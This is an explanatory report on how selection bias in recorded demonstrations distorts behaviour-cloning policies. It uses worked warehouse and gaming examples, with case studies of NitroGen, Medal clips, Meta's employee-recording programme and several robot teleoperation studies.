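# Correcting demonstrator selection bias before imitation learning

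## What imitation learning copies and what selection bias means

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to do a task by copying recorded demonstrations of it. The demonstrator may be another computer program or a person controlling a robot. Engineers use imitation learning when the behaviour they want is easier to show than to score with a formula. Pomerleau's ALVINN, which steered a vehicle from camera images, was an early example in the late 1980s, and imitation learning is now used in robotics, self-driving cars and text generation. A system trained this way has no information about the task beyond its recordings, so if the demonstrators differ from everyone else, or if someone discarded certain attempts before training, the system copies the effects of that too.

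A state is the situation at one moment, as far as the system can sense it, and an action is what the demonstrator does there. For example, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a person who steers a character around obstacles from a keyboard. The character's position and the nearby obstacles make up the state, and the choice to move forward, turn or stop is the action. An episode, which many papers call a trajectory, is one attempt at the task from start to finish, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

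Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It cuts all the episodes into state–action pairs, pools them, and adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the actions the demonstrators took. With M recorded pairs, the quantity to minimise is

L(π) = −(1/M) Σⱼ log π(aⱼ|sⱼ)

A pair adds nothing to the sum if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 1. It adds 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same loss for policies that output probabilities.

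No term in this formula measures whether an action was good. Santana says behaviour cloning assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, let the demonstrator follow any policy and ask only how close the clone comes to it, which fits the formula better. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer "teacher" to the usual "expert" because a teacher's information need not carry any expertise.

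### Behaviour, given that someone recorded it

Suppose 1,000 people each drive a delivery cart once through the same warehouse. At one junction, 600 careful drivers go around the loading bay and the other 400 take a shortcut across it. Careful drivers are also warier of cameras, so each of their episodes has a 10% chance of entering the training data, compared with 40% for drivers who take the shortcut. The dataset then holds about 60 careful episodes and 160 shortcut episodes. A clone trained on it takes the shortcut 73% of the time (160 out of 220), while only 40% of all the drivers take it.

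To see where the 73% comes from, attach to every episode an indicator R, equal to 1 if the episode is in the training data and 0 if it is not. The loss averages over recorded pairs only, so with plenty of data its value at a given state s approaches

−Σₐ P(a|s, R=1) log π(a|s)

This sum splits into two parts. One is the entropy of the recorded actions, which the policy cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded behaviour and the policy, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The best the policy can do is therefore π(a|s) = P(a|s, R=1). Behaviour cloning learns what people do in a state given that someone recorded them doing it. Bayes' rule connects this with what people do in general:

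P(a|s, R=1) = P(a|s) × P(R=1|s, a) / P(R=1|s)

At the junction, P(a|s) for the shortcut is 0.4, and its recording probability is also 0.4. The overall recording probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22, so the shortcut's share of the recorded data is again 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73. Only the ratio between the two recording probabilities matters. Drivers who take the shortcut are four times as likely to be recorded, which changes the odds for the shortcut from 2 to 3 to 8 to 3. Collecting more data in the same way would not change the shortcut's share, since a million drivers would yield 220,000 recorded episodes, of which 160,000 would be shortcuts.

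The usual check on a trained model, measuring its loss on held-back episodes, does not help either. The clone's loss at the junction is about 0.59, while a policy with the true 40% rate has a higher loss of 0.81. The held-back episodes went through the same selection as the rest, so a policy that reproduces that selection gets a lower loss.

By Bayes' rule, the recorded behaviour in a state s matches the general behaviour only if P(R=1|s, a) is the same for every action a that people take there. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) presents a general theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues: a conditional distribution P(y|t) is recoverable as P(y|t, S=1), where S=1 marks the selected cases, if and only if y is independent of S given t. The theorem applies to imitation when y is read as the action and t as the state. If the condition fails, no choice of network or training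 schedule will recover the population's behaviour from the recorded pairs alone. The analyst also needs outside data about the population or further assumptions.

The effect of selection bias also depends on how engineers use the policy. Many deployed policies always take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. With data on all 1,000 drivers, such a policy would go round the loading bay every time, because 60% of drivers do. Trained on the 220 recorded episodes, it cuts across every time. Selection bias also affects policies that output a single number, such as a steering angle. *Physical AI* notes that where demonstrators disagree, an absolute-error loss trains the policy towards the median action and a squared-error loss towards the mean. Selection can move the median from one side of the loading bay to the other, and it shifts the mean towards whichever group the data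 over-represent.

### Two places where episodes drop out

An episode is recorded (R = 1) only when a person contributes (C = 1) and someone keeps that person's episode (K = 1). The recording probability is then P(C=1) × P(K=1|C=1), and both factors can depend on behaviour.

The economist James Heckman made the same distinction for survey data in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1977). He traced selection bias to people who select themselves (wages are recorded only for women who chose to take a job) and to analysts who decide which records to use. His example of an analyst's decision is the common practice of including only families that stayed together throughout in studies that follow married women's work over several years. In his account, both kinds of selection operate in the same way, because a relationship fitted to the selected records mixes people's behaviour with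 the rule that selected them.

The clone comes out the same whether careful drivers decline to take part or engineers discard their episodes. In one hypothetical case, 10% of careful drivers and 40% of shortcut-takers agree to carry a camera, and the engineers keep every episode. In another, 40% of both groups agree, but the engineers drop three quarters of the careful episodes for running over a time limit. Both cases leave 60 careful episodes and 160 shortcut ones, and so produce the same clone. The difference matters for repairing the data, because the 180 careful episodes dropped in the second case were recorded and may still exist, while those missing in the first case were never recorded. Real datasets usually combine both kinds of loss.

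### Ignorable selection, non-ignorable selection and positivity

How much an analyst can do about selection depends on what drives it. Let X stand for background facts, such as age or years of experience, that the analyst has about everyone of interest, whether or not they are in the data. Selection is ignorable if, among people with the same X, the chance of being in the data does not depend on how they behave. It is non-ignorable if it still does. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, write the non-ignorable case as P(s|x, y) ≠ P(s|x), where s is their selection indicator and y is the outcome.

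Statisticians call the two cases "missing at random" and "missing not at random", following Donald Rubin's classification. The first name is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* describes a calculus course where students with low scores on an opening test are more likely to drop out before the final one. If dropping out depends only on the opening score, which the analyst has for every student, the final scores are missing at random. *Investigating the missing data mechanism in quality of life outcomes* gives an example of data missing not at random, also called non-ignorable, in which a patient is too weak to fill in a questionnaire about quality of life, so the answer is missing because of what it would have been.

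Selection in the warehouse example can be ignorable or non-ignorable, depending on the available data. Suppose every careful driver works days, every shortcut-taker works nights, and the company has a roster of all 1,000 drivers with their shifts. Shift then explains the whole gap between the 10% and 40% participation rates, and selection is ignorable given shift. Without the roster, and with nothing else to tell the two groups apart, selection of the same 220 episodes is non-ignorable. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) models participation with a logistic regression that includes a coefficient γ on the outcome, where γ = 0 is the ignorable case. For the drivers without a roster, γ is log 6, about 1.8, because the odds of being in the data are 2 to 3 for a shortcut-taker and 1 to 9 for a careful driver. Nobody could calculate γ from the 220 episodes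 alone, because they include no unrecorded drivers for comparison.

Selection is "ignorable" when the known variables are enough to correct the bias, for instance by weighting each episode according to its chance of being recorded. The bias remains if no correction is made, so a company that has the roster but doesn't use it still gets a clone that cuts across 73% of the time. Whether selection is ignorable also depends on the analysis, not just the dataset. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* (Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal, 2022) shows that standard estimates sometimes remain valid in cases that analysts usually class as non-ignorable, provided that the analysis conditions on the right variables.

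Correcting selection bias also requires positivity, which means that every relevant kind of episode has some chance of entering the data. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), which deals with surveys of volunteers, relies on positivity to identify averages across the full range of background characteristics. If every careful driver refused a camera, the warehouse data would contain only the 160 shortcut episodes. The clone would always take the shortcut, and reweighting couldn't fix this because there would be no careful episodes to weight. Even a nonzero chance of being recorded may be too small. At a probability of 0.1%, the 600 careful drivers would supply an average of 0.6 episodes.

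Missing episodes are a different problem from missing variables, though the two can look alike in the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes medical records in which doctors seem to disagree about treatment because the blood pressures they were all responding to were not recorded. Something similar could have happened at the junction if the 400 cut across only when they could see that the bay was empty, and the cart's sensors could not detect this. The recordings would then lack a variable, and recovering the episodes removed by selection would not explain why the drivers differ.

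### Bias relative to which target

So far the 73% has counted as an error because we chose to compare it with the rate among all 1,000 drivers. Selection bias is a gap between the recorded episodes and a target population, meaning the people and episodes whose behaviour the policy should reproduce, so "bias" has no definite meaning until someone names that population. If the target is all users, the right rate at the junction is 40%. If it is competent users, for example the 600 careful drivers and 200 of the others, the right rate is 25%. If it is the best available behaviour, the right rate depends on whether the shortcut is safe. If the shortcut is safe and faster, the right rate is 100%, and the uneven recording has moved the clone in the right direction.

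Imitation learning researchers have often not stated what behavior they are targeting. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists "Who should demonstrate?" among the questions a designer must answer, and observes that many methods implicitly assume a single expert, which leaves no demonstrators to choose between. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses "bias" for what suboptimal experts may bring into a dataset, which assumes that the target is good performance. If the target were a faithful model of ordinary drivers, leaving out the poor ones would introduce bias. Curators who want skilled performance leave out poor demonstrators on purpose. For example, the selection method in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) drew 76% of its picks from demonstrations labelled "Better", compared with 30% for a random draw.

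Selection bias is also separate from compounding error, the best-known weakness of behaviour cloning. Compounding error occurs when a small mistake after deployment puts the clone in a state that its demonstrators rarely or never visited, where its next mistake is likely to be larger. For discrete actions, the damage grows at most polynomially with the length of the episode, and Foster and colleagues show that the log loss can remove the dependence on length when total reward is bounded. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the damage can grow exponentially for continuous actions such as steering angles.

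Selection bias and compounding error can occur separately. A clone that cuts across the loading bay exactly 73% of the time and otherwise drives perfectly has the full selection bias but no compounding error. A clone trained on all 1,000 drivers could take the shortcut at the right rate and still drift into a shelf. The two problems also need different remedies. DAgger, a standard treatment for compounding error, lets the clone drive and asks a demonstrator for the correct action in each state it reaches. If the demonstrators are the same people who agreed to carry cameras, the clone learns to steer away from the shelf but still takes the shortcut 73% of the time.

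## How contributors and episodes come to be selected

The warehouse example used two invented recording probabilities, 10% and 40%. For a real dataset, nobody knows these probabilities in advance, and often nobody can work them out afterwards. But a researcher can usually learn from a paper's account of its data, or a company's memo to its staff, how the episodes got into the dataset.

Whether behavior is recorded and kept can depend on the person (some people never install the recording software), the state (the software runs only in certain applications), the action (an engineer deletes stretches where the player does nothing) or the outcome (people save what went well). Selection that depends only on the state does not change the probability of each action in that state, but the other three kinds can.

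### Game footage

Behaviour cloning requires a record of which buttons the player pressed, but most gameplay videos show only the game. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) therefore collected videos with an "input overlay", a picture of the controller in a corner of the screen that shows each button lighting up as the player presses it. A separate model detects the presses from this picture. The team then used behaviour cloning to train one policy on more than 1,000 games.

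The raw collection contains 71,000 hours of footage from 38,739 videos by 818 creators, or about 87 hours per creator. Overlays showing a player's controls began among speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, and later spread to other expert and casual players. The team chose videos to cover a range of games, genres and skill levels, which should offset some of the speedrunning influence. The collection still excludes people who never show their controls or who play with a keyboard, because the pipeline detects gamepads by matching each video against about 300 controller pictures. An analyst can see who made a video, but not why that person displays the controls or how everyone else would have played the same level.

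The second loss is much better documented. When the team trained on all 71,000 hours, the model predicted the "null action" (no button pressed, sticks at rest) too often. They cut the videos into chunks and kept only those in which the player was doing something in at least half of the timesteps, which left 55% of the data, about 40,000 hours. If, for example, players press something 80% of the time in the kept chunks and 20% of the time in the rest, doing nothing makes up 47% of the footage before the filter and 20% after it. That may suit a game-playing agent, but the filter also removes some deliberate waiting, such as when a player stands still until a guard has walked past. Because the rule is public and exact, anyone who reruns the pipeline on the original videos can count which actions dropped out.

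General Intuition, a New York company, trains game-playing agents on footage from Medal, a platform where players share short clips. SiliconANGLE's *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M* reports that more than 10 million monthly users upload roughly 2 billion clips a year. That is an average of at most about 200 clips per user, though frequent uploaders presumably contribute many more and so make up a larger share of the data. The notes to Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, a podcast interview with the company's chief executive, Pim de Witte, mention 3.8 billion highlight clips with the player's actions attached. Because the actions come with the clips, the data need not be limited to players who display their controls in an on-screen overlay.

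Players had to think a moment was worth keeping for it to become a clip. The podcast notes describe the material as "peak human gameplay", which sounds like selection for skill. But according to PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises 134m to train AI agents using gameplay videos*, De Witte said that players usually upload highly positive or highly negative moments, and that this gives the company useful edge cases. The clips would then over-represent triumphs and disasters and mostly omit ordinary play.

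This kind of selection by outcome also changes the mix of actions, because some actions lead to memorable outcomes more often. Suppose 10% of players rush through a doorway and the rest wait. Half of the rushes end in something memorable, whether a brilliant win or an absurd death, as do 4% of the waits. If players save 20% of memorable moments and 1% of the others, rushes make up 40% of the saved clips. An analyst could not detect this from the clips alone and would need a sample of the same players' ordinary play.

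### Meta's recording of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told its US-based employees in memos that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and to take occasional snapshots of their screens. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that the memos, seen by Reuters, called the tool the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Meta wanted examples of things its models did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

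Meta deliberately chose its own employees as demonstrators. In leaked audio quoted in Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program*, Mark Zuckerberg told staff that models improve fastest by "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the people a company could hire to perform tasks. That reasoning supports recording Meta's staff if the goal is to model skilled computer use, but they would be a skewed sample for modelling office workers in general.

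The software also ran only on work-related apps and websites, which is selection by state. A spokesperson said that safeguards protected "sensitive content" but did not specify which kinds of data Meta would leave out, so outsiders cannot tell which screens were missing.

Meta's staff had no way to opt out at first, but heise's *After protests* reports that some employees repeatedly ignored the consent request and others found ways to disable the program in their device settings. Those who disabled it probably know their computers better than average and may well use more keyboard shortcuts, which are among the things Meta wanted to record.

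In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and widened the grounds for exemption. People could apply if they handled sensitive material, worked remotely and were worried about bandwidth, or often worked away from a power socket. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the memo did not give the criteria for approval. All three grounds relate to the kind of work a person does, so even exemptions granted for technical reasons would have reduced the recordings from some jobs more than others.

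Unlike an exemption, a pause depends on what the employee is about to do. Suppose an employee has just sent a report and is looking at an empty inbox. In 80 of 100 such moments, the employee continues working, and in the other 20 does something personal, such as messaging a doctor. If the employee pauses the recording before half of the personal actions, the recordings contain 80 work actions and 10 personal ones, so the personal share falls from 20% to 11%. Conditioning on the recorded state cannot explain this gap because the screen looked the same in all 100 cases. The employee's intention affected both the pause and the next action, but the software had no access to it, so the selection is non-ignorable in the previous section's terms.

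The pause can also remove work unrelated to the reason for it. Recording resumes automatically after 30 minutes, so an employee who pauses to write a two-minute message and leaves the pause running removes another 28 minutes of ordinary work from the data. A log of pauses would show how much time is missing, but not what people did in it. Staff had complained that the tool could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. If everyone paused before filling in an immigration form, the data would contain no examples of that task, and positivity would fail for it.

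Meta suspended the programme before anyone outside the company could see how people used the button. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported on 22 June that Meta was halting it after the whole company had been able to see sensitive data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended two months later and that Meta had indicated participation would be optional if it returned. A voluntary version would have the same self-selection problem as the warehouse cameras. Meta has not said whether it used the recordings to train any model.

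Training data for coding assistants can lack whole accounts in a similar way. A hypothetical vendor might train on individual subscribers' sessions unless they opt out, while its contracts with companies forbid training on business accounts. The vendor would know which accounts are missing, and perhaps their country and subscription type, which is more than NitroGen's makers could know about players without overlays. But it wouldn't know why people opted out. Positivity also fails for any work done only on business accounts, such as repairing a large private codebase under a company's review rules. The data could include a programmer's hobby projects but none of the work they do for their employer.

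### Robot operators

Robotics experiments often have so few demonstrators that researchers can check whether differences between them affect the policy. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 novices and 4 experts to put a mug in a box by steering a simulated robot hand with their own hand movements. Each person made 100 attempts. Three groups of six novices each saw a different on-screen drawing of the robot hand, while the experts saw its real shape.

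The experts succeeded in 90% of attempts. The novices who saw the same real shape managed 53%, with wide differences between individuals, and the best of the other two groups reached 73.5%. The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. Policies that used a depth camera and the robot's joint positions put the mug in the box within 400 steps about 48% of the time when trained on the real-shape novices' demonstrations, and 62% when trained on the experts'. For policies that instead used the positions of key points on the hand and the mug, the figures were about 56% and 70%.

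The experts' demonstrations were more useful for training even when the researchers compared only successful ones. But the evidence is thin, because the study compared six people with four, one of the experts was an author of the paper, and there was no statistical test between the groups. On a physical robot, after some extra training, the gap nearly disappeared, with the novices' policy succeeding 5 times in 10 and the experts' 6 times in 10.

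The study also selected its data in several ways, and documented them unusually well. The researchers withdrew one further novice who reached the 45-minute practice limit before qualifying for the main trials, so the slowest learner is missing. Of the 2,200 attempts, 727 failed and were left out of the training data. An attempt could fail just by running past the 18.8-second limit, even if the person was slowly and carefully getting the mug into the box.

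Keeping only successes also weighted the training data toward operators who succeeded more often, as the paper notes. The researchers drew the 100 demonstrations from each group's pooled successes, so a novice with 80 successes was four times as likely to supply any one of them as a novice with 20. Drawing the same number of successes from each operator would weight them equally, but the operator with the fewest successes would limit that number.

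Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, provide cleaner evidence that policies learn differences in how people demonstrate. Ten people used a remote-controlled robot finger to roll a peg they could not see. In some trials, a small display under the operator's fingertip reproduced the pattern of contact on the robot's finger, and in others it was off. With the display on, people finished 33% faster and their movements were 28% closer to the way they rolled the peg by hand. A policy trained on those demonstrations was 29% faster than one trained on demonstrations made without the display, and its movements were 31% closer to the natural ones. The first policy failed once before reaching 12 successes, and the second failed seven times. That difference is too small to rely on heavily, but the differences in speed and movement are clearer.

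The same people worked with and without the display, so the difference came from the equipment rather than from who took part. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the way people demonstrate affects how the policy moves. It is reasonable to infer that a dataset with too many clumsy operators would produce a clumsier policy in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

Operators can also decide which moments enter the data. In *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), a policy drives the robot while a person watches and takes over by touching the controls when something is going wrong. The researchers retrain the policy on the original demonstrations plus the moments when the person was in control. This is a form of DAgger in which the human chooses when to correct. The recorded states are those where that operator thought the policy was failing.

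Operators seem to differ in how readily they take over from a robot. Three operators with varying experience each supervised a robot arm hanging up a mug, for 25 episodes in each of three rounds. In the first round, before any retraining on their corrections, one operator was in control 34.6% of the time and the other two 16.1% and 16.4%. Some of that gap could come from the mug's starting positions, but it is large enough to suggest that one operator stepped in sooner or took longer to hand back control. If their episodes were of similar length, that person supplied about twice as much correction data as either of the others. By the end of the third round, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9%, 11.8% and 14.7%. These shares do not establish whose corrections produced the best policy, since a low share can mean either a good policy or a relaxed supervisor.

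Other experiments with the system did measure success, and the choice of moments sometimes made a large difference. Over eight tasks, adding 100 full demonstrations raised the average success rate from 25.6% to 58.3%, while adding 100 episodes of corrections raised it to 93.9%. In a simulated strawberry-picking task, policies trained only on demonstrations and corrections reached 92.8%, compared with 10.8% for policies trained on everything, including the segments where the policy was in control. Leaving out those segments made almost no difference in a task with a fridge and a radio, where the rates were 90.0% and 88.0%. Each method also gathered its corrections with its own policy, so the training sets differed in more than whether they included those segments.

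### The routes side by side

Some cases appear more than once because they lose data at more than one point.

| Case | What decides whether data enter | Selection by | What an analyst can learn about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen, overlays | The player displays a gamepad on screen | Person | Who made the video, but not why they show the controls |
| NitroGen, activity filter | The player is active in at least half of a chunk | Action | The exact rule |
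| Medal clips | The player uploads the moment as a highlight | Outcome, and person | Little without footage of ordinary play |
| Meta, staff and exemptions | The person works in the US, has no exemption and has not disabled the tool | Person | The grounds for exemption, but not the criteria for approval |
| Meta, permitted software | The app or website counts as work-related | State | Nothing exact outside Meta |
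| Meta, pause button | The employee expects to do something private | Action | At most when a pause began and how long it lasted |
| Coding assistant (hypothetical) | The account's settings and contract allow training | Person | Which accounts are missing, but not why people opted out |
| Mug-in-box study by Yamaguchi and colleagues | The attempt succeeds within 18.8 seconds | Outcome, and through it person | The result of every attempt |
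| Corrections in the system of Ai and colleagues | The operator takes control | State, and person | When each takeover happened, but not the operator's reason |

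## When selection changes the learned policy

The table sorts selection by person, state, action and outcome. Which of these change a cloned policy follows from the rule in the first section, the selection identity. With π(a|s) for the target population's behaviour and π(a|s, R=1) for the recorded behaviour, it reads:

π(a|s, R=1) = π(a|s) × P(R=1|s, a) / P(R=1|s)

Multiplying both sides by P(R=1|s) shows why it holds: each side is then the probability that someone in state s takes action a and that the episode enters the data. At the warehouse junction each driver makes one choice. Most episodes contain many choices, and people often keep or drop the whole recording at once. The recording probability of an action is then an average over every episode τ in which someone takes that action in that state:

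P(R=1|s, a) = Σ P(τ|s, a) × P(R=1|τ)

An action can be too common in the data for reasons unrelated to the action. It may lead to something people like to save, or the people who take it may be more willing to carry a camera.

### Selection on the state

If recording depends only on the state, the fraction in the identity is 1, so a flexible enough policy will learn the population's behaviour from enough data. But the data may include very few examples from some states.

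Even with a single demonstrator, having too few examples of one situation measurably harms the learned policy. In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) used one pre-trained expert policy to demonstrate picking up a block with a simulated robot arm. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each of three block positions: left, middle and right. They then cut one region to 9 demonstrations and raised the other two to 27, keeping the total at 63. Whichever region they cut, the clone picked up blocks there significantly less often than a clone trained on the balanced data. The same happened in a task with two behaviours, opening a drawer and moving a slider, when they cut one from 15 demonstrations to 10.

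The training loss counts every state–action pair equally, so mistakes in a rarely recorded state add little to it. If a state supplies 1% of the pairs, lowering the probability of the recorded action there from 90% to 10% raises the average loss by only 0.022. Held-out episodes rarely include that state either, so the usual test on them will not reveal the problem. *Physical AI* notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy encounters.

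Selection on the state leaves behaviour unchanged only if the recorder switches on and off step by step. Suppose 10% of clicks on a home screen open a banking page. Software that stops recording on the banking page still records the clicks that lead to it, so the clone also opens the page 10% of the time. If an engineer instead deletes every session that includes a banking page, those clicks are deleted too, and the clone never opens the page. The demonstrator's click determines whether a session reaches the banking page, so deleting sessions based on that state also selects on the earlier action.

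### Selection on a trait the policy has no access to

Let z stand for a trait of the demonstrator, such as skill or caution, that the recorded state does not include. The population's behaviour is a mixture of what each type of person does:

π(a|s) = Σ P(z|s) × π(a|s, z)

If recording depends only on the trait z, each type's behaviour π(a|s, z) stays the same in the data. The weight on each type changes from P(z|s) to P(z|s) × P(R=1|z) / P(R=1|s), so types that are more likely to be recorded get more weight. The warehouse junction was an example of this, with careful drivers and shortcut-takers as the two types.

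Demonstrators can also differ in less visible ways. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) points out that even people using the same strategy may complete a task slightly differently, which affects the estimate of what "the expert" does. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models each demonstrator's data as a mix of optimal and suboptimal policies in unknown proportions. In that model, if people with a smaller optimal share volunteered more often, the pooled data would contain more suboptimal behaviour even if nobody changed how they worked.

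Selecting demonstrators by a trait can also distort the learned policy even if the trait does not influence the action. Suppose a warehouse has 200 night drivers and 200 day drivers, and half of each group are bold. All night drivers pass through a narrow aisle, but only the bold day drivers do. On either shift, bold drivers speed in the aisle and the others do not. Of the 300 drivers who reach the aisle, 200 speed, or 67%. Now suppose that 90% of night drivers and 10% of day drivers, whether bold or not, agree to be recorded. The data then contain 180 night drivers in the aisle, of whom 90 speed, and 10 day drivers, who all speed, so the recorded rate is 100 out of 190, or 53%. Shift has no effect on speeding, but it is related to boldness among the drivers who reach the aisle, so selecting by shift changes the policy.

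Cloning a mixture of drivers causes another problem when episodes contain several choices. Suppose each driver passes three junctions and either takes every shortcut (40% of drivers) or none (60%). A clone trained on all of them, with no record of earlier choices in its state, takes each shortcut 40% of the time. It therefore takes all three in only 6% of runs and none in 22%. In the other 72%, it takes some shortcuts and skips others, which no real driver does. Selection changes these proportions, but the clone would mix the two styles even without it.

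A policy trained on demonstrations from two groups of operators can do worse than one trained on either group alone. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used demonstrations of a simulated robot placing a square nut on a rod. Two operators were experienced (labelled "Better" in the dataset) and two were inexperienced ("Worse"). With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds to finish, policies trained on the experienced pair succeeded 57% of the time and policies trained on the inexperienced pair 52%. Policies trained on an even mix of the two succeeded 47% of the time. Pooling also hurt within the experienced pair. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one of these operators did better than policies trained on both.

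Guo and colleagues chose the mixtures themselves, so they tested the effect of a mixture, not self-selection, and they had only four operators. Still, their result makes it unsafe to assume that a 10% rise in the share of poor demonstrators lowers the success rate by 10% of the gap between the groups.

### Selection on the action or its effects

Suppose players choose equally often between a safe play that succeeds 90% of the time and a risky one that succeeds 50% of the time, so their overall success rate is 70%. Risky plays are more exciting, so players upload 20% of them but only 2% of safe ones.

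Of 10,000 plays, the 5,000 risky ones produce 1,000 clips and the 5,000 safe ones produce 100. A clone trained on these 1,100 clips plays risky 91% of the time, so its success rate is 0.91 × 50% + 0.09 × 90%, or about 54%. The clone has learned each recorded choice correctly and executes both plays as well as the players do, but it fails more often than they do only because it chooses the risky play too often.

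The same distortion affects choices made earlier in the episode. Suppose each clip starts at a fork, where players choose a tower or a village equally often. In the tower they face the safe-or-risky choice above, and in the village they always play safe. The upload rate is 11% for tower episodes and 2% for village episodes, so 85% of the clips show the tower. The clone therefore chooses the tower 85% of the time instead of 50%, even though nobody uploads a clip because of the fork. Its overall success rate is 59%, compared with 80% for the players.

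Whether this kind of selection helps or hurts depends on what people save. If they saved only successes, for instance, the data would favour whichever action succeeded more often.

### Weighting by episode length

The weights can change even when every episode has the same chance of entering the data. If 100 people take 30 steps each and another 100 take 60, the fast group supplies 3,000 state–action pairs and the slow group 6,000. Behaviour cloning averages its loss over all 9,000 pairs, as in the formula *CUPID* (2025) gives for episodes of unequal length, so a slow person has twice the weight of a fast one. If fast people brake in 10% of their steps and slow people in 40%, braking makes up 30% of the pairs, compared with 25% if each person counted equally.

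Slow people contribute more state-action pairs to the pooled data because they spend more time on the task. This weighting is right if the target is what the population is doing at an average moment, but it leans too far towards slow people if the target is how an average person behaves. The extra weight falls only in the states where slow people take extra steps. At a junction that everyone crosses in one step, fast and slow people supply one pair each.

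In the nut-placing data, the inexperienced pair's demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long as the experienced pair's. The standard training software samples short sequences from every possible starting point, so when each pair supplied half the demonstrations, 66% of the sequences came from the inexperienced pair. With 100 demonstrations, clones of the inexperienced pair succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while clones of the experienced pair went only from 55% to 57%. Most of the gap at 25 seconds therefore arose because clones of the inexperienced pair were slower to finish the task.

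Guo and colleagues found that this extra weight does not explain why mixing operators requires more demonstrations. Under the standard sampling, a half-and-half dataset needed 15% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate results predicted. They then retrained the policies with every demonstration equally likely to supply a sequence, which corrects the weights but does not make the two groups' habits compatible, and the excess was still 14%.

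### Recovering the original behaviour from selected data

Causal diagrams can show whether selected data are enough to recover the population's behaviour. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) adds a selection node S that equals 1 if a case enters the data. S plays the same role as R in this report and has an arrow from every variable that directly influences recording.

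For imitation, the theorem from the first section requires R to be independent of the action given the state. The diagram shows whether this condition holds. It holds if the only arrow into R comes from the state, because fixing the state blocks the connection between the action and R. It fails if the action affects R, either directly or through the outcome. If people keep or drop whole episodes based on their final result, the condition fails for every action that can influence that result.

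The failure in the narrow aisle is less obvious. Shift affects recording, boldness affects speeding, and shift and boldness both affect who reaches the aisle. Statisticians call a common effect like this a collider. Looking only at drivers in the aisle makes shift and boldness related, which connects R to speeding.

The proof for selection on the action constructs two worlds that produce the same data. In one, players take the risky play half the time and upload 20% of risky plays and 2% of safe ones. In the other, they take it 91% of the time and upload risky and safe plays at the same rate. In both worlds 91% of the clips show risky plays, so no method can identify the world from the clips, however many there are. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the relationships or the size of the recording probabilities, but the analyst has to know which arrows are in the diagram.

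Outside data can help where the clips alone are not enough. Suppose the analyst has some variable c both in the selected data and, together with the state, for the whole population. If recording is independent of the action given the state and c, then by another theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues the original behaviour is

π(a|s) = Σ P(a|s, c, R=1) × P(c|s)

In the aisle, c is the driver's shift. Among recorded drivers there, 50% of night drivers and 100% of day drivers speed. Two-thirds of all drivers in the aisle work nights and one-third work days, so the formula correctly gives ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 100% = 67%. The warehouse employs equal numbers on each shift, so weights taken from the staff roster would be half and half. They would give 75%, which is too high. The formula requires P(c|s), the mix of drivers in that state, not P(c), the mix in the whole population. At the original junction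 the two were the same because every driver passed through it.

This matters for imitation because people's actions affect which states they reach. An analyst might know every driver's shift and still not know how many day drivers ever enter the aisle. A door counter or a log of vehicle positions could provide that number without recording what anyone does there.

Some information survives even direct selection on the action. Suppose half of plays are risky when the score is level and 20% when the player is ahead, and the upload rates are still 20% and 2%. The clips are then 91% risky when the score is level and 71% risky when the player is ahead. Both figures are too high, but selection has multiplied the odds of a risky play by 10 in both situations, so the ratio between the odds is still 4. Measured by that ratio, the clips correctly show how much more cautious players become when they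 are ahead, but they don't show how cautious players are overall.

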